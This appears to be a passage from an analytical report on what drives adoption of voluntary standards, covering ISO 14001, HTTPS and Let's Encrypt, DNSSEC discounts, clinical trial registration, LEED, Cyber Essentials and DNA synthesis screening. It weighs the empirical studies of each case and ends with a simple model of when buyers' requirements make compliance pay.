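| Government commitment to the environment | 0.24 (0.12) | 0.08 (0.06) |
| Country took part in drafting the standard | 0.64 (0.25) | 0.68 (0.14) |
| Presence of international campaign and civil groups | 0.25 (0.13) | 0.09 (0.05) |
| Exposure through trading partners | 0.30 (0.08) | 0.17 (0.05) |
| Exposure through countries that trade in similar products | 0.38 (0.04) | 0.62 (0.03) |
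| Certificates in neighbouring countries | 0.01 (0.03) | 0.07 (0.02) |
| Environmental law firms per person | −0.04 (0.02) | 0.01 (0.01) |
| Foreign investment | 0.28 (0.06) | 0.02 (0.03) |

Delmas and Montes-Sancho concluded that government commitment matters less as a standard matures, but their estimates support this only weakly. The early estimate is significant and the late one isn't, but that doesn't show that they differ. The difference is 0.16, with a standard error of about 0.13 if the estimates are independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The evidence that competitors' influence grows is much stronger, since that estimate rose by 0.24, almost five times the standard error of the change.

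Government commitment is also a loose measure of regulatory threat. Delmas and Montes-Sancho built it from ratings of how effective and accountable a government is and from the share of major environmental treaties it had ratified. Well-run democracies score highly on all of these, and their firms may have adopted ISO 14001 early for reasons other than fear of regulation.

Countries with many environmental law firms had fewer certificates at first, which fits American firms' fear that an audit would expose violations. The difference had disappeared by the later period. Foreign investment also mattered only early on, possibly because multinationals introduced the standard to new countries and local firms no longer needed that introduction once the standard was familiar.

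### Taking part in writing the standard

Countries that had sat on the committee that drafted ISO 14001 later had about twice as many certificates as otherwise similar countries. In this type of model, an estimate of 0.64 for a yes-or-no factor multiplies the expected number of certificates by *e* to the power 0.64, or 1.9, and the later estimate gives 2.0. The effect was therefore as large ten years after the launch as in the first few years, unlike the effects of most other factors in the table. *Déterminants de la diffusion internationale de la norme ISO 14001* (Grolleau, Lamri and Mzoughi, 2008) also found that taking part in the drafting was a major predictor of adoption, both for countries and for economic sectors.

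Delmas and Montes-Sancho suggest two explanations. Governments that helped draft the standard may have learned how to promote it at home, or their delegates may have steered the text towards what their own firms already did. In the second case, taking part lowers the cost of compliance, *C*, for those firms and may raise it for others.

A third possible explanation is that the countries with the most reason to send delegates were those whose firms already wanted an environmental standard, and those firms might have adopted it whoever wrote it. The data record only whether a country took part, so they can't separate this explanation from the other two. If drafting a standard makes firms more willing to adopt it, committee organisers should invite the most reluctant firms. If the firms that take part were simply willing already, inviting reluctant ones may weaken the text without bringing extra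 adopters.

### Evidence from a single industry

National totals combine industries as different as carmaking, health care and paint manufacturing. In *The Diffusion of Voluntary International Management Standards*, Delmas and Montiel (2008) studied only the chemical industry, in 113 countries from 2000 to 2003. They asked whether an industry's own programme, in this case Responsible Care, prepares firms for an outside standard or gives them an excuse to avoid it. Only some national chemical associations make Responsible Care a condition of membership.

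Countries whose chemical industry association required Responsible Care had 3.2 times as many chemical sites with ISO 14001 certificates as countries whose association had no such programme. Where the association left the choice to its members, the estimate was about 1.5 times, too uncertain to distinguish from no difference. Delmas and Montiel argued that firms learn from the first programme, so a company that has already set up an environmental management system for Responsible Care has less left to do for ISO 14001.

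This explanation fits the United States poorly, since earlier research there found that members of Responsible Care were less likely than other chemical firms to get certified. One suggested reason was that their existing systems worked well and converting them seemed a needless expense. The international pattern may also have a different cause. An association that can impose a programme on all its members probably represents a well-organised industry, which might adopt ISO 14001 sooner anyway.

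Delmas and Montiel found that trade exposure, the strongest influence in Guler and colleagues' model, had no significant effect on chemical firms. They suspected that industries such as carmaking, where big buyers demanded certificates, had driven the results in studies that pooled all industries. That is plausible, but their estimate for trade was positive, with a standard error slightly larger than the estimate, so a modest effect remains possible. If they are right, purchasing requirements work where a few large customers dominate an industry's sales, and the average across all industries is a poor guide to any single industry.

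### Whether exporting causes certification

Exporters are more likely than other firms to hold certificates, but they may also be better managed, and well-managed firms may get certified whether or not a foreign customer asks. For example, suppose 60 of 100 well-managed firms export, compared with 20 of 100 badly managed ones. If half of the well-managed firms and a tenth of the badly managed ones get certified, and exporting makes no difference within either group, then 32 of the 80 exporters have certificates (40%), compared with 28 of the 120 other firms (23%). Exporters are more likely to be certified in this example even though exporting has no effect on certification.

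Researchers try to account for differences between adopters and non-adopters by comparing firms of similar size, age and industry, but good management is hard to measure. In the North American comparison of certified and uncertified firms, those that already used quality management were more likely to get certified, so better management may explain some of the differences between the two groups. But adopters are not always the better firms. In a sample of 1,961 manufacturing sites, Ferron Vilchez (2016) found that those with more symbolic environmental behaviour were more likely to adopt ISO 14001.

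Causation can also run the other way, because a certificate can help a firm win foreign customers. Clougherty and Grajek, in *The Impact of ISO 9000 Diffusion on Trade and FDI*, studied data from 1995 to 2002 and found that the spread of ISO 9000 increased exports from developing countries and attracted foreign investment to them, but had no such effect in developed countries. Guler and colleagues had tried to rule out reverse causation by comparing certificates with the previous year's trade. But a one-year lag does not rule it out, because trade changes little from year to year and some firms start preparing for certification more than a year ahead in the hope of exporting.

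Selective publication adds to the problem. A small survey with a standard error of 0.3 needs an estimate of about 0.6 to reach significance, while a large one with a standard error of 0.1 needs only 0.2. If journals prefer significant results, the small surveys they publish will be those that happened to find large effects. Meta-regression, a method for analysing the results of many studies together, can detect this bias and estimate the effect without it. Liston-Heyes and Heyes (2019), in *Is there evidence for export-led adoption of ISO 14001?*, applied it to 20 years of published research. They found substantial publication bias, but also a genuine effect of exporting after correcting for that bias.

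The meta-regression is the best single piece of evidence that foreign customers encourage adoption, because it doesn't depend on one data set or one team's choices. But it can't remove an error that all the studies share. If none of them measured management quality well, combining them makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. Corbett's survey and the documented demands of European buyers strengthen the case for a real effect, since good management alone wouldn't explain why those buyers required certification in their terms.

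The effect probably also varies by country. Berliner and Prakash, in *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance*, proposed that exporters use ISO 14001 to reassure foreign customers only if their own country regulates badly. A customer who trusts a supplier's national regulator learns little from a certificate, so the reputational gain *M* in the earlier adoption sum is smaller.

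Country totals also don't show why anyone adopted a standard, and better statistics can't fix that. Guler and colleagues used government consumption to represent the state's power as a buyer, but that figure includes spending on schools and hospitals. They acknowledged that their trade measure could reflect customers' demands, shared ideas of good practice or plain copying. They also limited their claims to certificates, not daily practice.

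These comparisons also provide little evidence about how a standard's design affects its adoption. Every firm in the ISO 14001 studies faced essentially the same requirements and type of audit, whatever its country. The studies could therefore estimate the influence of trade or government, which varied, but not the effect of making the standard easier to check or much cheaper to follow. Both ISO standards were also very successful, so these studies explain where a successful standard spread first and fastest. Estimating the effect of cost requires a case in which the cost of following a standard changed sharply while the standard stayed much the same.

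## Before-and-after studies of falling costs

Web encryption comes close to being such a case. In December 2015 the price of adopting it fell to zero for almost any website, while the encryption stayed the same. Costs also changed for DNSSEC, a standard that protects the internet's address records from forgery, but only in the few countries that offer a discount for using it. Researchers can measure the uptake of both by scanning the network, so they don't have to rely on what website owners announce.

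### What it took to encrypt a website

HTTPS is the encrypted form of HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. It stops anyone between a reader and a website from reading or altering the page, and it lets the browser check that it has reached the right site. The site needs a certificate for that check. A certificate is a small file issued by a certificate authority, an organization that browser makers trust to confirm that an encryption key belongs to a particular web address. These certificates are unrelated to ISO certificates.

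*Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues) reports that in 2015 the five largest commercial certificate authorities charged an average of $178 a year for a certificate covering one address. The cheapest cost $69. The website's administrator also had to generate a key, prove control of the address, sometimes wait for days, and then configure the server, which often took more than an hour. Administrators had to repeat most of this work when the certificate expired, and about 20% of certificates expired before they were renewed. *Securing the Internet, One HTTP 200 OK at a Time* (Mayer, Krombholz and colleagues) reports a user study of why even experienced administrators struggled to set up HTTPS securely.

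Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, opened to the public in December 2015. Its certificates are free, and software on the website's own server requests and renews them automatically. Aas and colleagues, several of whom founded the service, argue that it needed both features, because a free authority can't afford staff to check millions of applications, and software can't easily renew a certificate if someone has to pay each time. The experience of an earlier authority, StartCom, supports their argument. From 2011 it gave away certificates for non-commercial use, but it didn't fully automate the process and it charged for cancelling certificates. Four years later, most page loads were still unencrypted.

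### How much of the rise came from free certificates

ISRG (2019), the organisation that runs Let's Encrypt, reports that the encrypted share of page loads worldwide rose from 39% to over 80% in the four years after Let's Encrypt issued its first certificates. Chrome's figures for 2019 ranged from 72% to 95%.

Most of that rise happened on sites that didn't get their certificates from Let's Encrypt. Thompson, Savage and colleagues (2018) pointed out that page loads are concentrated on a few popular sites. Until mid-2019, none of the hundred most popular sites used Let's Encrypt. Its certificates secured only 3.6% of the new encrypted connections that Aas and colleagues counted in a test version of Firefox.

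Aas and colleagues also followed about 141,000 websites that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019. Their counts give these shares:

| Date | No HTTPS | Let's Encrypt | Other authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, before the launch | 44% | 0% | 56% |
| January 2016 | 40% | 0.2% | 60% |
| February 2017 | 34% | 6% | 60% |
| January 2018 | 21% | 13% | 66% |
| January 2019 | 14% | 21% | 64% |

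The share of sites without HTTPS fell by almost 30 percentage points, and Let's Encrypt ended with 21% of sites, so it probably brought in no more than about 70% of the new adopters. The real figure may be much lower, because Aas and colleagues report that 75% of the long-lived popular sites using Let's Encrypt in 2019 had previously used another certificate authority. If that holds for the sites in the table, Let's Encrypt accounts for only about 5 of the 30 points.

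The timing suggests that browsers mattered more for these sites. In early 2017 Firefox and Chrome began warning people not to type passwords or card numbers into unencrypted pages. Over the next 11 months the share of sites without HTTPS fell by 13 points, compared with less than 6 in the previous 13 months, when certificates were already free. Other certificate authorities gained 6 points after a year of no growth, even though they had not cut their prices. Google had ranked encrypted sites slightly higher in its search results since 2014, so that can't easily explain a change of pace in 2017. The evidence is only suggestive, because hosting companies were adding Let's Encrypt to their services during the same months. These changes also reached websites everywhere at about the same time, leaving no unaffected group for comparison.

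Smaller sites fit the cost explanation better. For *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web*, Felt, Barnes and colleagues scanned the million most popular sites and found that the share offering HTTPS rose from 30% in April 2016 to 40% in February 2017, mostly before the warnings began. They credited Let's Encrypt and website-building services such as Squarespace. Among a hundred top sites, the share that sent every visitor to the encrypted version rose from 24% to 44% over about the same period. The researchers attributed this to public demand and to new browser features that work only on encrypted pages.

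Many owners of small sites never decided whether to use HTTPS. Before Let's Encrypt, their hosting company often gave them no way to turn it on, or expected them to supply their own certificate. By 2019 around 200 hosting companies had built Let's Encrypt into their services, and many of them encrypted every customer's site automatically. Squarespace alone had 4.9 million web addresses with these certificates. At the cheapest list price of 2015, that many certificates would have cost about $340 million a year. Even with the discount it could surely have negotiated, Squarespace would have had a strong reason to leave encryption as a paid extra.

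Automation also helped sites keep their certificates current. In 2019, 2.2% of popular sites with Let's Encrypt certificates had let them expire, compared with 3.9% of all HTTPS sites.

### Discounts for signed addresses

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a computer. Someone who forges a DNS response can send a visitor to a fake site. DNSSEC, introduced in 1997, lets a domain's owner sign its DNS records so that others can detect forgeries.

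Several parties have to act for this to work. Whoever runs the name's records, often the registrar that sold the name, creates keys and signs the records. The registrar then sends a fingerprint of a key to the registry, which runs a whole domain such as .com or .nl. Without the fingerprint, nobody can verify the signatures. The visitor's internet provider, or whoever else looks up the address for them, then has to check the signatures.

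The Dutch registry cut registrars' fees by €0.28 a year for each name correctly signed with DNSSEC, and the Swedish registry cut them by 10 kronor, about $1.10. Both tested every signed name daily. In *Understanding the Role of Registrars in DNSSEC Deployment*, Chung, van Rijswijk-Deij and colleagues found that 51.6% of .nl names and 46.7% of .se names were signed by the end of 2016, compared with 0.7% of .com names.

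Neighbouring countries make a fairer comparison than .com. *DNSSEC Operational Practices* (van Rijswijk-Deij, 2018) reports that DNSSEC adoption had reached 58% in Norway, which had also paid a discount, and 54% in Sweden, compared with 2% in Denmark and 1% in Finland. But the registries that paid discounts also promoted DNSSEC in other ways, so national totals can't isolate the effect of the discounts. Norway's registry ran free training courses, and the Czech registry combined rebates with training and marketing, according to CircleID's *DNSSEC Update from ICANN 42 in Dakar* (2011).

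Chung and colleagues found better evidence by comparing how the same company treated different domains. KPN, a Dutch firm, completed the signing of its customers' .nl names but not their .com names. Loopia, a Swedish firm, did the same with .se and .com names. When the researchers bought .com names from both, each company signed the name but lodged the fingerprint only after the researchers asked. Both firms could evidently do the work, but by default they finished it only for domains where someone paid them to.

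The size of the operator provides another test. A discount of €0.28 is worth €28 a year to a company with 100 names, but about €167,000 to TransIP, which ran almost 600,000 signed .nl names. If the money mattered, large operators should have signed far more of their names than small ones, but only in the domains with a discount. Van Rijswijk-Deij's figures for July 2017 show this pattern:

| Domain | Discount | Names signed, large operators | Names signed, small operators |
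|---|---|---|---|
| .nl | Yes | 63% | 9% |
| .se | Yes | 63% | 5% |
| .com | No | 0.8% | 1.0% |

Training and publicity could also have reached large operators more easily, but the two comparisons together are strong evidence that the discounts themselves raised uptake.

### What the discounts bought

Operators met the conditions that the registries tested for but did little more. Under official American guidance, operators should replace their signing keys regularly, every 90 days for the most common type, but neither registry made this a condition of the discount. Large operators failed to follow the advice for 92% of their signed .nl names and 94% of their signed .se names. Small operators, who had little to gain from the discount, did better but still failed for about 60% of theirs. In most of these cases, the operator never replaced the key during the study, which lasted more than a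 year.

The discounts also affected other domains. Operators with many .nl or .se names accounted for over a third of the signed names in .com, .net and .org, perhaps because it was simplest to sign everything they ran. About half of those signatures were useless because the fingerprint was missing.

Incomplete signing remains common. In *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals* (2025), Misell, Steurer and colleagues scanned 287.6 million names across many domains in April 2025. Of these, 5.5% had correct signatures, 1.1% were signed but lacked the fingerprint, and 0.2% failed verification for other reasons. Roughly one in five names with any DNSSEC set-up therefore had no working protection.

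### Why free signing attracts few users

Price seems to affect individual domain owners' choices. At the end of 2016, GoDaddy charged $35 a year for DNSSEC, and 0.02% of the domains it ran had working signatures. OVH offered DNSSEC free on request, and 26% of its domains had working signatures. The two companies' customers may differ in other ways, and about three-quarters of OVH's domains still had no working signatures even though DNSSEC was free.

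A signature mainly protects a site's visitors, not its owner. It stops visitors from landing on a forged site, but only if their provider checks it. Neither the owner nor most customers see any change, so *v*, the share of outsiders who can tell, is close to zero in the earlier adoption sum. In *DNSSEC deployment incentives*, a discussion among network operators, Frakes (2019) attributed low uptake at large companies to this invisibility and the extra work per name.

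Providers have even less reason to check signatures. If a website makes a mistake in its signing, a provider that checks will block the site and get the complaints, while one that doesn't will load it normally. Warren (2019), an operator in the same discussion, had switched off checking for several sites after such errors and saw no incentive to review them.

The Dutch discount rewarded signing domain names but not checking the signatures, and SIDN, the Dutch registry, acknowledges in *New incentives for security standards DNSSEC and DANE* that the country did much worse at checking. APNIC's *Bang for buck* (2018) reported that only one in five Dutch access providers supported DNSSEC. Dutch banks had almost completely ignored it, although they could easily have afforded to sign their domain names.

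Website owners and browser makers can also wait for each other to adopt a standard first. DANE, published in 2012, uses DNSSEC to let website owners vouch for their own encryption keys without a certificate authority. No major browser supported it, so website owners gained nothing by adopting it, and browser makers had no reason to support a standard that no websites used. Let's Encrypt avoided this problem by getting an established authority to vouch for it, so nearly every browser accepted its certificates from the start.

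### Defaults set by a few companies

In March 2015 PCExtreme, a Dutch hosting company, turned on DNSSEC for its customers. Within ten days the share of its .com, .net and .org domains that were fully signed rose from 0.44% to 98.3%. Cloudflare, which runs DNS records for other companies' customers, instead offered DNSSEC as a free option. A year later only 1.9% of its domains had keys, and about 40% of those lacked the key's fingerprint, which the owner had to copy to the registrar by hand.

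A company that changes a default does the engineering once for all its customers, and most of them never change the setting. In the 2025 scan, Google Domains and OVH, which both turn on DNSSEC by default, ran about 4% of the names but 36% of the correctly signed ones. More than half of their names were still unsigned. Misell and colleagues suspect that customers turned DNSSEC off because they saw it as a liability, though some of the names may also predate the default.

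One company's omission can also affect many domain names. The website builder Wix accounted for more than a third of the names in the scan that lacked only the fingerprint. The providers that check signatures are similarly concentrated. When KPN turned on checking for its customers, it covered 30% to 40% of Dutch internet users at once, according to SIDN's *DNSSEC adoption heavily dependent on incentives and active promotion*.

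In 2017, three operators ran over 80% of Sweden's 737,000 signed domain names, so a registry that wants a standard to spread may need to persuade very few operators.

### When cost was the binding obstacle

Browsers already supported HTTPS, but price and labour held back its adoption by small websites. The largest sites could easily afford $178 a year for a certificate. Many of them were still paying for certificates in 2019, when free ones were available, so their earlier delay in adopting HTTPS must have had other causes.

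Low adoption of DNSSEC had more to do with the lack of a benefit than with a high cost. A discount of €0.28 can't have covered any large expense, so signing one more name must have cost a big operator very little. Yet operators signed fewer than one in a hundred names under .com, where they gained nothing by it. A tiny payment could change the decision because the costs and benefits were both close to zero. A payment that small would not persuade a company to adopt a standard that delays a product by months, and neither HTTPS nor DNSSEC caused that kind of delay.

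Norway's experience suggests that a subsidy doesn't always have to be permanent. Its registry gave regular discounts for only two years, then paid a final bonus in December 2017. The head of the registry told SIDN that the share of signed names had stayed about the same since. By the time the incentives ended, the registrars had built their signing systems and would have gained little by switching them off.

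## Before-and-after studies of requirements set by buyers, journals and funders

The Dutch and Swedish registries paid people to follow a standard. A buyer, journal or funder can instead refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't, and losing a contract or a publication usually matters far more than €0.28. These requirements start on a known date, so researchers can compare uptake before and after. Medical journals refused unregistered clinical trials, Californian cities set a standard for their own buildings, and the British government set one for its suppliers' computer security. The United States has tried to impose a similar requirement for synthetic DNA.

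### Trials that leading journals refused to publish

A company can make a useless drug look effective by running five trials and publishing only the two that went well. Registration makes this easier to catch because researchers enter each trial and the main outcome they plan to measure in a public database before the first patient joins. Outsiders can then see which trials were never published and which switched to a more favorable outcome. *Registration of clinical trials* (Bhatt, 2008) reports that drug companies and researchers resisted at first because they feared registration would be burdensome and stifle competition.

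In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members run some of the most prestigious journals in medicine, announced that they would stop publishing unregistered trials. Under the deadlines given in *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates*, researchers had to register a trial before enrolling anyone if it began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005, and had until 13 September to register older trials. The register had to be non-profit and free to search. According to *The ICMJE and URM*, only ClinicalTrials.gov, at the US National Library of Medicine, qualified at the time. An editor could check that a trial was registered by looking up its registration number.

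Zarin, Tse and Ide, in *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005*, counted 13,153 registered trials in May and 22,714 in October, a rise of 73%. Registrations at a Japanese registry peaked around September 2005, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. The United States and Japan had different laws and funders but faced the same deadline from the journals, so the deadline probably caused most of both increases.

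The peaks overstate the lasting change, though, because researchers were also registering a one-time backlog of older trials. Registrations in Japan then fell below 40 a month and stayed there for about two and a half years. From April 2007 researchers also had to register trials to apply for certain government health grants, but registrations didn't begin to climb until June 2008 and rose quickly only from April 2009. This long delay makes it hard to attribute the growth to the grant condition.

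Some of the new entries were also of little use. Zarin and colleagues found that companies left the main outcome field blank for about a quarter of the trials they registered during those five months, so nobody could later tell whether they had switched outcomes. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* reports that the editors warned they would treat entries with missing or uninformative fields as inadequate.

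Registration became normal, but many trials still escaped it. *Association between trial registration and treatment effect estimates* cites a 2009 study in which 28% of trials in ten leading general and specialist journals had no registration. In another study, of trials in MEDLINE, a large index of medical papers, the figure was 39%. Mathieu, Boutron and colleagues, who produced the 28% figure in *Comparison of Registered and Published Primary Outcomes in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2009), also recorded when and how well researchers had registered:

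| Registration | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before the trial ended, with a clear main outcome | 147 | 46% |
| Before the trial ended, with the main outcome missing or unclear | 39 | 12% |
| Only after the trial ended | 48 | 15% |
| None | 89 | 28% |

Late registration defeats the purpose, because researchers who have seen the results can register whichever outcome looks best. Even the 147 trials in the top row may include some that researchers registered after enrolling patients, which the editors' rule forbade for new trials.

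The journals also had no power over results that nobody submitted. A company that wants the option of publishing in a leading journal has to register a trial at the start, before it knows how the trial will turn out. If the trial goes badly, the company can choose not to write it up. American law now requires many trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) found that only 41% of 4,209 trials had reported their results on time, and 64% had reported them at all.

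### Californian cities and green buildings

Medical editors wanted to change what researchers did. Cities' rules for their own buildings didn't apply to private builders, so any effect on those builders would be a spillover. In 2005, for example, Irvine began requiring new public buildings of more than 5,000 square feet to be certified under LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings. That year Santa Cruz required the higher silver rating for public buildings of any size. The non-profit body behind LEED reviews each application itself, so a city only needs to see the certificate.

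In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) used data on 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008 to study whether private developers also adopted LEED in cities with a green building policy for government buildings. Simply comparing cities with and without a policy would be misleading, because a city whose voters care about the environment is more likely both to pass one and to attract green developers.

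Simcoe and Toffel therefore compared each city that had a policy with similar cities that didn't, using coarsened exact matching. This method sorts each characteristic into broad bands and compares only cities in the same band on all of them. For example, a city of 60,000 people with middling incomes and strong support for environmental ballot measures would be compared only with others like it. Their measures of environmental preference included votes on ballot measures and the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses. They dropped Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and San Jose from this comparison because no other city resembled them closely enough. They also left out seven cities whose policies covered private buildings, because developers there had no choice.

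Private developers registered more buildings for LEED in cities with a policy than in the matched cities without one. More local architects, contractors and other professionals also passed the LEED accreditation exam. Matching can't rule out differences that nobody measured, such as faster permits for green projects. But Simcoe and Toffel found the same two effects in neighbouring cities that had no policy, when they compared those cities with matches of their own. This is the most convincing part of the study, because faster permits in one city wouldn't explain more green building in its neighbours.

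They considered three reasons for the spillover:

- **Awareness.** The policy might have drawn developers' attention to LEED. The effect should then have been larger in cities with greener voters, but it wasn't.
- **Lower prices.** Public orders might have made green materials and services cheaper. That should have mattered most in small cities with few suppliers, but the effect was, if anything, larger in big ones.
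- **Coordination.** Developers may have been waiting for architects who knew the standard, while architects waited for clients who wanted it. This is the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner described, and a city that promises to buy green buildings can end it.

The third explanation, coordination, requires architects and developers to influence each other. To test whether architects influence developers, Simcoe and Toffel looked at accredited professionals who had qualified because of policies in distant cities. If developers register more buildings where there are more of these professionals, the professionals are probably the reason, provided that the distant policies don't affect the developers in some other way. To test whether developers influence architects, they used differences in how much new construction cities had. Both links were positive, as the explanation requires, though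 they acknowledged that this was not a direct test of it.

Excluding the four largest cities, the average city had only 1.64 private buildings registered over the eight years. Registration records an intention to certify, and certificates usually followed two or three years later. Certification depends more on design features than on measured energy use, and the evidence that LEED buildings cost less to run is mixed.

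Simcoe and Toffel warned against applying their results everywhere. Governments account for about a quarter of American spending on construction maintenance and repair, a share that few other industries match. LEED was also still new. Several studies had found that certified buildings earned 3% to 5% more in rent, so a developer could hope to recover the cost of the extra design work and paperwork, about $30,000 for the median project. A safety standard that mainly protects strangers offers no such return, so a city's example might do much less to encourage its adoption.

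### Cyber Essentials and British government suppliers

Cyber Essentials is a British certification scheme covering five basic protections, such as firewalls and software updates, against common cyberattacks. DSIT, the government's technology department, describes two levels. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and an outside body verifies the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, independent testers also examine a sample of its systems. The certificate lasts a year.

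Since 2014, suppliers bidding for certain public contracts have had to hold one of the scheme's two certificates or show that they have equivalent protections, according to the UK government's *PPN 014 Cyber Essentials Scheme* (2025). The rule first applied to contracts involving sensitive and personal information. The scheme also began in 2014, so there is no long period without the rule to use as a comparison. The figures can still show how far the scheme has spread beyond the firms the rule covers.

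NCSC, the government's cybersecurity agency, had counted more than 50,000 certificates by 2019, and the total reached 100,000 in 2022. These totals include renewals, so the number issued in a single year is a better guide to how many organisations are certified. NCSC's *Cyber Essentials brochure* lists 37,298 basic and 11,950 Plus certificates for the year to March 2025, a combined rise of 19% on the year before. Britain has about 5.5 million businesses, so even if every basic certificate belonged to a different business, only about 0.7% would be certified.

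That percentage makes the scheme look weaker than it is, because most British businesses consist of one self-employed person. CyberSmart, which sells help with certification, estimates in its *Cyber Essentials statistics* that 7.38% of small businesses and 1.44% of micro businesses hold a certificate. By that estimate, more than nine in ten small businesses still had not adopted a fairly cheap standard after a decade of government support.

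The official evaluation of the scheme, published in 2024, included a survey of 606 respondents, according to Computer Weekly. *UK government urges businesses to strengthen cybersecurity with Cyber Essentials certification* reports that the most common motive for certification, given by 35%, was to meet the requirements of government contracts. If that share holds for all certified organisations, the rule accounts for about 13,000 of the 37,298 basic certificates. The rest had other motives, so the scheme reaches beyond government suppliers, but the rule may have little to do with that wider reach.

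Most firms outside government supply chains have never heard of Cyber Essentials. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) cites a government survey in which only 12% of businesses were aware of the scheme, a smaller share than two or three years earlier. The large manufacturers that adopted ISO 9000 also required it of their own suppliers, but few British companies seem to do this with Cyber Essentials.

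Who has to learn the standard may explain the contrast with LEED. An architect who qualifies in LEED to work on a public library can use the same knowledge on a private office block, so a city's rule makes LEED easier for developers who have never worked for the city. But when a government contractor secures its computers, other firms still have to secure their own.

The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* reports that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a claim on their insurance. Some of that gap probably exists because organisations that were already careful find it easier to get certified, not because certification prevents attacks.

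### DNA companies that check their orders

Laboratories that need a particular stretch of DNA usually order it from a company, which makes it from a sequence the customer supplies. Someone could order parts of a dangerous virus this way. Some companies screen for this by comparing each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, an expert reviews it and the company checks that the customer has a legitimate use for the DNA.

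The DNA synthesis industry wrote its own screening standard and chose the stricter of two versions. In 2009 GeneArt and DNA2.0, two of the largest manufacturers, proposed checking orders automatically, without expert review. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that this would have been faster and cheaper, but that critics considered it less effective than what many companies already did, and its backers withdrew it within months. That November both companies joined three others in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol included expert review. Companies had reasons to accept the extra cost, since they wanted a say in any future regulation and knew that a single attack with purchased DNA would damage all of them.

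The five founders said they had about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. The US government issued its own voluntary guidance in 2010, and Epstein and colleagues cite a 2015 report that found compliance "pervasive". The consortium has since grown to 36 members, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* still puts its market share at roughly 80%. Either the new members have only replaced share that the founders lost, or people are still repeating an old estimate.

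Market share also makes adoption look wider than a count of companies does. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), by the American think tank IFP, counts roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, so the 36 members are less than a fifth of them. Some non-members screen too, but a malicious customer needs to find only one company that doesn't. In IFP's model of such a customer, screening achieves very little until more than half of companies do it.

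IFP attributes the remaining gap to companies having to pay for screening while the public gets almost all of the benefit. Free software can check sequences, but checking each customer costs $14.04 with a human reviewer. A recent study cut that to $1.18 with AI assistance. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* points out that companies that screen also risk losing buyers who want their DNA quickly and with few questions.

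Outsiders have had trouble telling who screens well. *Screening State of Play* drew on answers from 18 of the 56 organisations its researchers approached. Fourteen of the 18 were consortium members, so companies with something to hide probably stayed away. Practices varied even among those that answered. Epstein and colleagues describe a 2024 test in which 36 of 38 companies were willing to supply DNA from which a skilled person could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. Twelve of the companies were consortium members. The consortium called the test misleading on the grounds that the orders came from people connected with well-known laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and that its members had screened them correctly.

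#### The American funding condition

To reach the remaining companies, the 2015 report had suggested requiring scientists with federal grants to buy gene-length DNA only from companies that screened. These scientists buy a very large share of the gene-length DNA sold in the United States, so companies would have a strong incentive to screen. The government adopted the idea in 2024. Suppliers would declare for themselves that they met the requirements, and the rule was due to start on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it by August, a deadline the administration missed by 15 months. In the meantime, Epstein and colleagues heard from researchers who weren't sure which guidelines still applied.

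*New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the security non-profit NTI, sets out the terms of the new policy, which came out on 5 November 2026 and takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal life-sciences funding who buys synthetic DNA, or the benchtop machines that make it, must use certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), and use a screening system that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. NIST will also test suppliers with simulated attacks. A laboratory that breaches the policy can lose its funding and be barred from new grants for up to five years, and one researcher's breach can count against a whole university.

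The condition on American grants is too recent for before-and-after figures. The best early sign is an anecdote from IFP about a German company that bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for those grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) predicts that access to the American market could spread screening abroad without a treaty, and the anecdote supports this.

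Buyers without federal money can still use any supplier. NTI expects companies that serve only private customers to have little reason to pay for screening, and it wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law covering every supplier. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a broader rule that would cover any company, foreign or domestic, that sells listed sequences to any buyer in the European Union.

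### When a procurement hook works

The same sum can describe a journal's refusal, a city's building rule and a funder's condition. Suppose a firm earns a yearly profit *P*, of which a share *s* comes from customers who demand the standard. If it lost those customers, it could replace a share *a* of that profit by selling to others. As before, *C* is the cost of complying and *p* is the chance that somebody exposes a false claim. Honest compliance pays only if it costs no more than a pretender can expect to lose:

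*C* ≤ *p* × *s* × *P* × (1 − *a*)

An invented DNA company makes a profit of $1 million, 40% of it from grant-funded laboratories. Screening would cost $200,000 a year. If the funder caught the company falsely claiming to screen, it would lose the profit from those laboratories but could replace a quarter of it through other buyers, leaving a loss of $300,000. If the funder's tests catch 90% of false claims, the expected loss from a false claim is $270,000, so the company screens. If suppliers certify themselves and the funder catches only 20%, the expected loss is $60,000, so the company doesn't screen. Even with the better tests, it wouldn't screen if it could replace 60% of the lost profit, because the expected loss would be only $144,000. The expected loss is the profit at stake multiplied by the share the company can't replace and the chance of being caught, so a low value for any one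 of these can defeat an otherwise strong requirement.

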